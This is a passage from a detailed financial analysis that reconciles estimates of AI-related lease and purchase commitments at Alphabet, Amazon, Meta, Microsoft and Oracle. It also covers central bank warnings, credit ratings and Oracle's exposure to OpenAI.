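The other $309 billion or so must come from Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet's leases, but Yamada did not give amounts for them. Some of it is surely growth, as Microsoft's future leases more than tripled in the year to June. Some may be due to the estimates in Nikkei's data. Microsoft's March report was a 10-Q, which can leave out purchase commitments, so Nikkei may have had to estimate them or use an old figure. Nikkei may also have used the narrower of Alphabet's two totals, which would have lowered its count by about $100 billion.

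The two counts also start from similar figures. According to Yamada, the total had grown eightfold in four years, so it must have been about $206 billion in 2022. Schürmann's figure for 2021 is $197 billion. If Nikkei had used a much narrower definition throughout, its starting figure would probably have been lower than Schürmann's.

The growth multiples are less comparable than the amounts because they depend heavily on the starting year. Nikkei found that Oracle's commitments had grown more than 30-fold in four years, while Schürmann's figures give 91-fold growth in five. Both can be right if Oracle's commitments, which were $3 billion in 2021, had risen to as much as $9 billion by 2022. Starting from 2022 would then cut the multiple by up to two-thirds.

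### Adding suppliers and guarantees

The August counts for larger groups of companies agree closely with Schürmann's when limited to the same five. Morgan Stanley's total for the five hyperscalers is just over $2.7 trillion, about 2 percent more than Schürmann's.

The Wall Street Journal counted $2.4 trillion in purchase commitments and future leases at the four major cloud companies, according to MacroMicro. The four are probably Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, because Schürmann's figures for those companies add up to $2.373 trillion. Adding Oracle's $273 billion to the newspaper's figure gives about $2.67 trillion, close to the Flossbach von Storch estimate of $2.7 trillion.

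The three counts agree closely, which is good evidence that nobody made a large arithmetical mistake. Their agreement is much weaker evidence that the total is complete, because all three depend on what the same five companies chose to disclose.

Morgan Stanley's larger total of $3.1 trillion includes about $400 billion for Nvidia and Broadcom. In the bank's breakdown, as Axios reported it, the five hyperscalers' future leases come to $1.1 trillion, the same as in Schürmann's study. Purchase commitments for all seven companies come to $1.7 trillion, compared with Schürmann's $1.55 trillion for five, so the two chip companies probably account for about $150 billion of purchases. The remaining $300 billion or so covers guarantees, other financial support and any leases the chip companies have.

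Most of that $300 billion probably belongs to Nvidia and Broadcom. If they have $400 billion of commitments and $150 billion is for purchases, the other $250 billion is for something else. All of these amounts are differences between rounded numbers, and each could easily be off by $100 billion.

The hyperscalers' share of the guarantees would then be around $50 billion, close to the $56 billion that Meta could owe under its two residual value guarantees and its promise to buy cloud capacity. Adding $56 billion to Schürmann's total gives $2,702 billion, almost exactly Morgan Stanley's figure for the five. So guarantees may be the main reason the bank's count is slightly higher. But the bank also had a lower figure for Alphabet, and its count would need at least another $10 billion to make up for that.

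These are the steps from the smallest count to Morgan Stanley's (in billions of dollars):

| Step | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Moody's: five companies' future leases at the end of 2025 | | 662 |
| Growth in these leases by June 2026 | +434 | 1,096 |
| Purchase commitments and similar contracts | +1,550 | 2,646 |
| Morgan Stanley's higher count for the same five, possibly guarantees | at least +54 | over 2,700 |
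| Nvidia and Broadcom, including their guarantees | about +400 | over 3,100 |

The table includes the purchase commitments because the counts differ in scope, but much of the $1,550 billion was also new. Alphabet signed almost a third of it between March and June.

MacroMicro counted more than $3.5 trillion, using filings up to the end of August. The firm wrote that the commitments "had risen further" since the Wall Street Journal's article, but its breakdown suggests a difference in scope. About 85 percent of the $3.5 trillion, or just under $3.0 trillion, is for purchases and leases, which is about the same as the newspaper's total. Guarantees and special purpose vehicles make up about 10 percent, or $350 billion, and investments in AI start-ups less than 5 percent. An investment that a company has already paid for is an asset on its balance sheet, so only promised investments belong in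 a total of future payments.

The five-company figures are the best to compare with the $2.7 trillion. The larger totals contain more double counting, but they are more useful for finding out who would lose money if AI demand fell, because they include Nvidia's guarantees.

### What each count calls debt

Several of these counts compare the commitments with the companies' debt. The results range from slightly more than the debt to four times as much, mainly because "debt" means something different in each.

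Moody's put the $662 billion of leases at 113 percent of its own adjusted measure of debt, so that measure was about $586 billion. Nikkei compared its $1.65 trillion with about $1.35 trillion of recorded debt. Morgan Stanley put recorded debt and leases at only $770 billion, although it covered two more companies, so Nikkei's $1.35 trillion must include other liabilities, such as unpaid bills. It is probably more comparable to the $1.55 trillion of total liabilities in Schürmann's table.

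A headline saying that hidden debt "exceeds actual debt" can therefore be true or false depending on the definition. The commitments are about four times the recorded amount in Morgan Stanley's figures, but only 1.2 times in Nikkei's. Part of that difference is due to growth between March and June, but Nikkei's ratio would have been above two even in March if it had compared the commitments with loans and leases alone.

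### Growth since June

No count in the first table goes beyond June, apart from some agreements signed shortly afterwards. Two German articles on finanznachrichten.de give later figures. *KI-Boom auf Pump* (2026), a September press release, put the large US technology companies' hidden debts at $2.6 trillion, which matches Schürmann's total. The other article, from November, gave a figure of $3.2 trillion.

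Nikkei's count makes the November figure more credible as a total for the five hyperscalers. The debts had reportedly almost doubled in six months. If those months ran from March to September, the debts should have started at a little over $1.6 trillion, which is close to Nikkei's March figure of $1.65 trillion.

Alphabet reported $1,055 billion in purchase commitments and future leases at the end of September, $153 billion more than in June. According to a Chinese report on Meta's latest filing, Meta had about $825 billion in commitments. If this covers the same items as Schürmann's $628 billion, Meta's commitments grew by $197 billion. Updating only these two companies' figures raises the five-company total to about $3.0 trillion.

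Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle would then have to add another $200 billion for the total to reach $3.2 trillion. That would be an 18 percent increase in one quarter, about the same as Alphabet's 17 percent and well below Meta's 31 percent. So $3.2 trillion is plausible for the five companies alone, and would mean their commitments grew by more than a fifth between June and September.

In all these counts, some of the growth may come from Alphabet and Microsoft widening their definitions rather than signing new contracts. Alphabet's rise between March and June is the clearest case of real growth.

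### How the Federal Reserve counted

The Fed publishes a Financial Stability Report twice a year. The November edition was the first since at least 2024 to include a section on how companies finance data centers, "Leverage in the Data Center Buildout". The section covers Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle from 2020 to the second quarter of 2026.

The Fed counted more than $1 trillion of leases that had not begun and more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees. Morgan Stanley's figures for the same seven companies are similar, at $1.1 trillion of leases and about $2 trillion of other commitments. The Fed therefore probably used "take-or-pay" broadly, to cover most purchase commitments. A strict definition would have produced a lower total because it excludes orders the buyer can still cancel.

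All the amounts are undiscounted, and the Fed warned that they are "not directly comparable" with debt. Fed governor Michael Barr called the $3 trillion a "potential maximum nominal value" in a speech in Milan on November 16. A company is very unlikely to owe the maximum on a guarantee, because that would happen only if the building became worthless. It is much more likely to owe the full rent on a lease that has not begun.

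Press reports differ on the same companies' recorded debt. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that it passed $800 billion by the second quarter, while Barr expected it to do so before the end of the year. Barr's timing is more likely, because Morgan Stanley found only $770 billion in August for the same seven companies, even with leases included.

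The Fed also published two figures for AI borrowing that are easy to confuse with the commitments. Companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing in 2026 by October, about five times as much as in all of 2023. Outstanding public debt of this kind was more than $1.1 trillion, which happens to be close to the hyperscalers' future leases. This debt includes borrowing by other companies, such as data center developers. Adding it to the commitments would count some money twice, because a developer repays its loans from the hyperscaler's rent.

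### What the Federal Reserve concluded

The Fed was mainly concerned with how commitments connect strong companies to weaker ones. 东方财富网's *美联储重磅报告：“AI热”推高估值与债务* (2026) gives the example of a developer that borrows against a hyperscaler's lease without immediately affecting the hyperscaler's balance sheet.

Similarly, *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值* (樊, 2026) explains that chip companies often guarantee the resale value of the chips that an AI developer or a smaller cloud company pledges for a loan. In many cases, the chip companies and hyperscalers have also bought shares in these customers, which spend the money on chips or computing power from them. The Fed calls this "circular financing" and concluded that the large companies' exposure to a downturn could be much greater than the liabilities on their balance sheets.

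The commitments shift some risks back to the large companies, but other investors still hold many of them. According to the Fed, high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private debt funds own the riskier parts of the debt. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data center developers, utilities and the vehicles that finance them. That figure includes ordinary lending to some of the most profitable companies in the world, so it is not an estimate of possible losses from AI. The Fed described the banking system as sound and resilient, and it examines these exposures in its annual stress test.

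The Fed compared investment in data centers with the telecommunications boom that began in the 1990s. Data center investment may soon exceed the investment in that boom. Strong cash flows let the hyperscalers invest on this scale with less borrowing than the telecom companies needed, but that began to change in 2026. Advanced computing accounted for less than 6 percent of the debt that nonfinancial companies with good credit ratings issued in 2023, and for about 31 percent in 2026.

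The people the Fed consults have also become more worried about AI. In September and October, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked 23 contacts at banks, funds and advisory firms about the main risks to the financial system. Twenty named AI, compared with 10 of 20 in the spring. Twelve named the second most common risk, a broad fall in the prices of risky assets. The sample is small, and the answers are not the Fed's own view.

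Barr was less worried about direct losses than the $3 trillion might suggest. EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026) summarizes his speech, in which he argued that the debt behind the boom was still limited and that the largest banks had plenty of capital. He saw more danger in indirect effects. Because investors can't easily tell who would bear the losses, they may sell everything connected with AI when sentiment worsens. Hedge fund borrowing is at its highest level since the Fed's data begin in 2013, so a sharp fall could force the funds to sell too, which would push prices down further.

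## How to judge whether the commitments are a debt burden

Press reports that call the commitments "hidden debt" overstate both how hidden they are and how much they resemble debt, but the companies still have to pay them. That will be much harder for Oracle, whose commitments are more than six times its equity, than for Amazon, whose commitments are about half its equity.

### Is "hidden debt" the right name?

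The ten numbers behind the August total are in public filings, though readers can easily overlook them. In a Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives, Chris Bryant added up more than $2.5 trillion from similar notes in company filings and argued that the companies should disclose more about what they sign. That is a fair complaint about Alphabet, which does not say what products its $811 billion will buy.

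"Hidden" better describes some guarantees and vehicles that the total leaves out. Mark Habib, who heads digital infrastructure at S&P, said in October that there was probably "more (debt) out there that we are not seeing" (Jones, 2026, *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known*). He meant deals that the hyperscalers do not report and S&P does not rate, and he had no estimate of their size.

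A borrower has already received the money and only has to repay it, while a firm with a purchase commitment has yet to pay and yet to receive what it is buying. The burden of a commitment is therefore the amount by which the price exceeds what the purchase is worth to the buyer. For example, a firm that has to pay $10 million for a machine now worth $4 million to it has a burden of $6 million.

The best argument for calling the commitments debt is that the companies can't easily get out of them. Once a landlord delivers a building, the tenant owes rent for the whole first term, even if the building is empty. This applies to nearly all of the $1.1 trillion of leases, except for an unknown share of Microsoft's that is conditional.

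Purchases vary more. According to Bryant, hyperscalers try not to order too many AI chips in advance, although these are usually the most expensive items in a data center. Microsoft's Amy Hood said the company can slow such purchases if demand weakens. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors, "If the demand isn't there, we won't spend the capital."

Orders for memory chips are harder to cancel because the chips are scarce. Suppliers insist on multi-year contracts and typically secure them with deposits or financial guarantees. Micron, an American memory maker, has agreements of about five years that cover at least $100 billion of future revenue. Meta cannot freely use almost $11 billion of its cash until it has met obligations under "multi-year infrastructure purchase agreements", which end between 2028 and 2030. Meta did not say whether these agreements are for memory.

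Meta describes all of its roughly $349 billion of purchase commitments as non-cancellable. Alphabet has $707 billion in contracts with more than a year to run, and it counts flexible contracts only up to their minimums. Together these make up about two-thirds of the five companies' $1.55 trillion in purchase commitments, so most of that total is probably hard to get out of.

### What rating agencies add to debt

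Rating agencies adjust a company's reported debt so they can compare companies that rent with companies that borrow and build. Moody's explained in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026) that it will count the new data center leases as debt when they begin and treat the rent as interest. It expects a "material increase" in the companies' adjusted debt, partly offset by higher earnings.

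Agencies usually leave equipment orders out of debt. Bryant considers this fair, because the equipment has not arrived and does not yet earn anything.

S&P seems to have gone further when it cut Oracle's rating in July, adding the $260 billion of future leases and $13 billion of purchases to its debt calculation, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. But S&P probably did not use the full amounts in its main debt ratio, which is debt divided by EBITDA (yearly earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization). It expects that ratio to be around 4.5 in the year to May 2027.

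Adding the full $273 billion to Oracle's recorded debt and leases would raise the total from $168 billion to $441 billion. A debt-to-EBITDA ratio of 4.5 would then require about $98 billion of EBITDA. S&P expects Oracle to have a cash deficit of nearly $42 billion after capital expenditure of $90 billion to $95 billion, which implies operating cash flow of only about half that EBITDA. So S&P more likely counts each lease when it begins, as Moody's does, or uses a much lower present value.

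PPC Land's article also helps explain why Oracle's purchase commitments look so small. The $13 billion is mainly for data center power. Bryant found another $19 billion in Oracle's annual report, for "cloud infrastructure assets" under five-year contracts. At least part of that must be missing from Schürmann's total, because it is more than the $13 billion counted there. If all of it is missing, Oracle's commitments total $292 billion.

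### What discounting and the purchases themselves change

Another objection to calling the commitments debt is that the amounts are undiscounted. This matters a good deal for leases. Judging by the Oracle and Microsoft figures, the liability recorded when a lease begins is likely to be 60 to 75 percent of the amount in the notes. Moody's warned that discounting would lower its February ratio of future leases to debt, which was 113 percent. Applying the 60 to 75 percent estimate would bring that ratio down to between 68 and 85 percent.

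Discounting matters much less for purchases, because they fall due sooner. Suppose Alphabet pays the $200.7 billion due by June 2027 evenly over the year and the other $610.3 billion evenly until the end of 2030. At 5 percent, the present value of its $811 billion is about $730 billion, or 90 percent of the full amount. If the other companies' purchases follow a similar schedule, discounting reduces the total for the five from $2.65 trillion to between $2.1 trillion and $2.2 trillion. That is still nearly three times their recorded debt and leases.

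The companies also get something for their money. They own the servers and memory they buy and can use or sell them, though this equipment loses value quickly. They can't sell a leased data center or borrow against it, as Moody's pointed out, so leasing saves money upfront but leaves them less flexible if the industry changes. The electricity they buy is useful only if the data center is running.

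"Future debt" is a reasonable name for the leases, because most of them will become recorded liabilities. "Orders" is more accurate for the purchases, although an order for something the company no longer needs can be as expensive as a loan. The rating agency KBRA (2026) similarly recommended analyzing debt-like obligations, operating commitments and guarantees separately. It counted about $3.2 trillion in total across the three categories at the five hyperscalers, Nvidia and Broadcom, up from $575 billion at the end of 2024.

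### Commitments compared with equity and recorded debt

Readers can compare the commitments with each company's finances using the figures in Schürmann's appendix. Recorded debt here means bonds, loans and leases that have already begun, and it totals $773 billion for the five companies.

| Company | Commitments divided by equity | Commitments divided by recorded debt | Equity as a share of total assets |
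|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 1.4 | 7.5 | 69% |
| Amazon | 0.5 | 1.2 | 50% |
| Meta | 2.4 | 5.6 | 58% |
| Microsoft | 1.3 | 4.3 | 58% |
| Oracle | 6.3 | 1.6 | 16% |
| All five | 1.4 | 3.4 | 56% |

The ratio of commitments to recorded debt is a poor guide to which company is in trouble. Alphabet has the highest ratio because it has borrowed so little, while Oracle's is low because it already owes so much.

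The ratio to equity is more useful, because equity absorbs losses. Oracle would lose all its equity if what it has promised to buy or rent turned out to be worth 16 percent less than the agreed price. For Meta, the figure is 42 percent, for Alphabet 71 percent and for Microsoft 79 percent. Amazon would still have almost half of its equity even if everything it has promised to buy or rent were worthless. This test is crude, because the data centers the companies already own would lose value in the same slump, while losses on rent or electricity would be spread over many years.

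Only the leases will directly increase recorded debt. If recorded at 60 to 75 percent of their reported amount, they would add $660 billion to $820 billion, roughly doubling the $773 billion of recorded debt if the companies paid nothing off in the meantime. Oracle's equity would fall from 16 percent of its assets to about 10 percent. Schürmann considers an equity ratio below 30 percent low to critical for companies with long-term business models.

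### Cash flow and borrowing

Companies pay their commitments with cash, so cash flow is a better test than equity of whether they can meet them. Morgan Stanley expected the five hyperscalers, Nvidia and Broadcom to have about $1 trillion of cash flow in 2027, presumably from operations, according to 金融界's *摩根士丹利研报，七家科技巨头，AI表外承诺超3.1万亿美元* (2026). Their $3.1 trillion of commitments equals about three years of cash flow at that level.

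Commitments equal to three years' cash flow would be manageable if the payments were spread over the next 15 years, as some of the rent is. But Morgan Stanley also expected the seven companies to spend more than $1.2 trillion on capital expenditure in 2027, over $200 billion more than their expected cash flow. Some of that spending will pay for purchases already included in the commitments, and the cash flow is what remains after paying for electricity and rent on operating leases.

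The strain is clearest in free cash flow. In July, Alphabet reported negative free cash flow for the first time since its shares began trading in 2004. Amazon's was also negative in the second quarter, and Meta expected negative free cash flow in the third. Rijo reported that Alphabet's third-quarter free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion, despite a profit of $26.2 billion.

Since Alphabet's capital expenditure was $51.4 billion in that quarter, its operations must have brought in about $42 billion. At that rate, they would bring in $169 billion a year, less than the $200.7 billion of purchase commitments due by June 2027. This comparison slightly overstates the shortfall, because some of the commitments are for electricity and content, and operating cash flow is measured after paying for those. But Alphabet also wants to buy things it has not yet ordered, so it will need to use its savings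 or raise money unless its cash flow grows quickly.

S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) also forecasts negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 at all five hyperscalers and at SpaceX, with no recovery until 2029. S&P generally assumes in its models that revenue will grow faster and capital expenditure more slowly in 2028.

The companies are borrowing to fill the gap. Schürmann counted more than $220 billion of bond issues by the end of July 2026 and cited a JPMorgan estimate that the hyperscalers will borrow $2 trillion. Morgan Stanley noted that the companies have also suspended share buybacks and sold new shares.

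Alphabet's operations still produce a lot of cash, and the company needs outside money only because it invests even more. The claim in the English version of the study that the hyperscalers "can no longer finance their operations on their own" is therefore too strong. Alphabet could borrow less by investing less, though long contracts limit how fast it can do that. S&P expects the six companies to spend more than $7 trillion on data centers and other AI investment between 2025 and 2030, according to Jones. Even if the whole $2.7 trillion counted towards that, it would cover less than 40 percent, so much of the later spending is not yet under contract.

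### Credit ratings

Four of the five companies still have very good credit ratings. The S&P ratings below come from The DESK's *Ratings & Analysis* (2026), except for Oracle's, which S&P has since lowered. The Moody's ratings are from February.

| Company | S&P | Moody's |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | AAA | Aaa |
| Alphabet | AA+ | Aa2 |
| Amazon | AA | A1 |
| Meta | AA- | Aa3 |
| Oracle | BBB- | Baa2 |

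AAA and Aaa are the highest ratings, and BBB- is S&P's lowest investment-grade rating. Debt rated lower is called high-yield or "junk", and many bond funds are not allowed to hold it.

KBRA found that six of the seven companies it counted had debt, including leases, of less than 1.5 times yearly earnings. The exception is almost certainly Oracle. In a later count, Moody's described data center leases as equivalent to long-term debt but saw little threat to the investment-grade ratings of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, according to a post on the investor platform Webull. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because even Amazon, which had the lowest Moody's rating of the four in February, could drop five steps and still be investment grade.

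Smaller downgrades are more likely. According to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, S&P set out in September how much debt each company could take on before its rating was at risk. Microsoft has the best rating but could lose it if its debt, leases and similar obligations reached only about one year's EBITDA. Amazon's rating could come under pressure around 2027 if its earnings do not improve or its capital expenditure does not slow.

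Amazon would still be a strong borrower after a downgrade, but Oracle is one step above junk. S&P could lower Oracle's rating again if it expects the company's debt to stay above 4.5 times EBITDA, or if it no longer expects positive free cash flow by fiscal 2029. Oracle has about $117 billion of dollar bonds in the main indexes, and funds that track investment-grade indexes would have to sell them if Oracle fell to junk.

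### How much of the bill customers have promised to pay

Hyperscalers can pay part of their commitments with revenue from the new capacity, because customers have already signed contracts to rent much of it. A hyperscaler's backlog is the revenue it has contracted for but not yet earned, listed in filings as "remaining performance obligations".

Backlog matters most for Oracle, which S&P says relies more on outside customers than its rivals do. Oracle's backlog is $638 billion, 2.3 times its commitments of $273 billion. OpenAI accounts for about half of the backlog, or $319 billion, so the other customers' contracts still exceed Oracle's commitments.

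This comparison is too favorable to Oracle for two reasons. First, backlog is revenue, and Oracle has to pay for servers, electricity, staff and interest out of it, as well as rent. Second, Oracle's new leases last longer than OpenAI's main contract with Oracle, which is worth $300 billion over five years, according to Scott (2026), in *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts*. The leases run for 15 to 19 years. If Oracle used all the leased space for five-year customer contracts, it would still owe between two-thirds and three-quarters of the rent, or about $173 billion to $192 billion, when those contracts ended. It would then have to find new customers or renew on whatever terms the market offered.

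The value of a large backlog also depends on the terms of the contracts. SpaceX's deal to rent computing power to Anthropic first looked like a multi-year commitment, but it turned out to be a 180-day lease that either side could cancel with 90 days' notice, as PPC Land reported.

For the other hyperscalers, it matters how much of the backlog is for cloud computing and how much of the data center capacity serves the company's own products. Google sells capacity to Anthropic, for example, but its servers also run Search and YouTube, which earn money without long contracts. A small backlog is therefore less worrying at Alphabet or Meta than at Oracle. Where OpenAI or Anthropic accounts for a large share of the backlog, payment depends on whether that developer can keep raising money or earn enough itself.

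### If OpenAI paid Oracle only half

S&P said Oracle's main risk was that OpenAI might be unable to pay. Oracle might then be left with data centers that it could not give up, or could lease to other customers only on worse terms.

A rough calculation shows how much would depend on timing. Spread evenly, OpenAI's contract is worth $60 billion a year. Since OpenAI makes up half of the backlog, suppose it also uses half of the leased space. Its share of the rent is then about $8 billion a year. Equipping all the buildings would cost at least $300 billion by the earlier estimate, so OpenAI's half would cost about $150 billion, or $25 billion a year if the equipment lasts six years. These are the results, in billions of dollars a year:

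| | OpenAI pays in full | OpenAI pays half, after Oracle has bought all the equipment | OpenAI pays half, before Oracle has bought half of the equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Rent | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Depreciation of equipment | 25 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Left for power, staff, interest and profit | 27 | −3 | 9.5 |

If OpenAI cut back, Oracle would lose $150 billion of revenue over five years, while its $273 billion of commitments stayed the same. If Oracle had already bought all the equipment, it would not recover the cost of the buildings and servers. If the cutback came early enough, Oracle could cancel or postpone the remaining equipment and would mainly owe rent on empty space, about $4 billion a year.

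Oracle could also rent the unused half to new customers. At half the original price, that would bring in another $15 billion a year. But if OpenAI failed to pay, it would most likely be during a general slump in AI, when other companies would also have spare capacity.

Oracle said in November that it had secured all the funding it needs to fulfil the OpenAI contract. It expects positive free cash flow in the second half of fiscal 2028 (December 2027 to May 2028) and more than $30 billion in fiscal 2029. The statement addresses whether Oracle can build the data centers, but not whether OpenAI can pay for them. In this scenario, OpenAI would leave $30 billion a year unpaid, about as much as Oracle's entire free cash flow target for fiscal 2029.

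Oracle has some protection because its newer contracts require customers to pay part of the price in advance. It also planned to sell $20 billion of shares in 2026, and S&P considers it firmly committed to keeping an investment-grade rating.

### What later profits will have to cover

Today's commitments will reduce profits for years after the companies have signed them. The following amounts are only illustrations, because the companies don't publish enough detail for a forecast (in billions of dollars a year):

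| Cost | Assumption | Yearly amount |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | $1 trillion of the purchases is equipment that lasts five to six years | 167–200 |
| Rent | $1.1 trillion of leases with an average length of 10 to 20 years | 55–110 |
| Interest | $2 trillion of new debt at 5 percent | 100 |
| Total | | 322–410 |

S&P put the five companies' 2026 capital expenditure at about $750 billion, or 38 percent of their revenue, according to The DESK. That implies revenue of about $2 trillion, and these costs would take 16 to 21 percent of it. The actual increase in costs would be lower, because depreciation on older equipment will end. But the companies also need revenue to pay for electricity and staff.

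Depreciation depends heavily on how long a company expects its equipment to last. Schürmann found in the annual reports that all five hyperscalers have lengthened their estimates for servers and network equipment in recent years. Most started at three years and now use five or six. Amazon has returned to five years for some equipment.

Assuming a longer useful life for equipment raises reported profits at first. A $60,000 server costs $20,000 a year over three years but only $10,000 a year over six. If it becomes obsolete after four years, a company using the six-year schedule still has $20,000 on its books and has to write that off at once. Amazon estimated that extending the life of some heavy machinery from 10 to 13 years would raise its 2025 operating income by about $0.9 billion.

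AI hardware lasts only four to six years, so a six-year depreciation schedule assumes the longest life in that range. If $1 trillion of equipment lasted four years instead of six, annual depreciation would be $83 billion higher, at $250 billion.

None of this changes free cash flow, because the company has already paid for the server. That is one reason Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative while its profits were still high.

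### The Bank of England's warning and the markets

Central banks are more concerned about losses spreading to others than about one company's ratios. In its *Financial Stability Report* of November 26, the Bank of England (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area had become more likely to spread. The Federal Reserve had raised similar concerns two weeks earlier.

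The Bank of England estimated the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. It expected the companies to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that this is about 8 percent of all bonds from investment-grade companies. The commitments could become harder to meet if investors lowered their expectations for AI revenue, and the off-balance-sheet part makes it harder to judge whether the companies could pay.

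The $4 trillion includes debt already on balance sheets, as well as leases, purchases, guarantees and backup commitments. It also covers SpaceX, according to Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026). EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) stressed that the figure is not a forecast of losses.

The figure is consistent with Schürmann's. The August total, updated for Alphabet and Meta, is about $3.0 trillion, and recorded debt and leases add almost $0.8 trillion. SpaceX and the guarantees could easily account for the rest.

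Investors had become more nervous by then. In October, bonds of smaller AI cloud companies such as CoreWeave fell to increasingly stressed prices, Jones reported. After Meta's third-quarter results, an indicator of its credit risk rose to a record because of worries about its AI spending, according to 界面新闻. In the week before the Bank's report, Nasdaq Composite companies lost more than $4 trillion in market value, though prices then partly recovered.

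These price falls are weak evidence about the commitments. The Bank found that hedge funds had made recent market moves larger by reducing their borrowing, and rising interest rates also pushed down bond prices. It described the effects on other markets as limited and the UK financial system as resilient.

S&P did not think the October bond sell-off called for new ratings. In its December outlook for 2027, summarized in EconoTimes' *S&P Warns AI Buildout Could Raise Credit Risks in 2027* (2026), S&P expects loans to remain available, with weaker borrowers paying more and losing access sooner. This is better for Microsoft than for Oracle or the developers that rent to Oracle.

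### The case that demand will cover the spending

Optimists argue that the companies are signing long contracts because customers want more computing power than the companies can supply. Hyperscalers usually sell capacity to AI developers for several years at a time, so customer contracts will cover part of the commitments. Oracle's backlog kept growing even after it began asking for advance payment, which is better evidence of demand than signed contracts alone, and S&P took this as a sign of strong demand. When Microsoft and Amazon reported results in July, their shareholders welcomed signs that the data centers were paying off. If demand lasts, securing scarce memory early will also look like a good decision.

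The demand is vulnerable because much of it comes from companies that depend on investors. S&P warned that it could reverse if leading AI developers could no longer raise money or stopped selling their services below cost. S&P also noted that none of the six hyperscalers it rates has published a figure for the return on its AI investment, according to Wallstreetcn. It therefore assumes that the companies know what they are doing and that the investments will pay off. Its fairly reassuring ratings for four of the five depend on this assumption.

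Current demand is good evidence that the hyperscalers can fill the data centers opening now, but much weaker evidence that they can fill one that opens in 2030 with a lease until 2045. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could cover the losses from many mistakes with income from their other businesses, while Oracle has much less income to draw on.

Schürmann did not predict a crisis either. The five companies' average equity ratio rose from 46 to 50 percent between 2021 and 2026. Their financial debt exceeded their freely available liquid funds by $123 billion in 2026, but Oracle accounted for $105 billion of that. Schürmann wrote that the destruction of capital "cannot be ruled out" and that write-downs would be inevitable if business turned out worse than expected. In Schürmann's view, people can at best roughly predict whether the investments will pay off.
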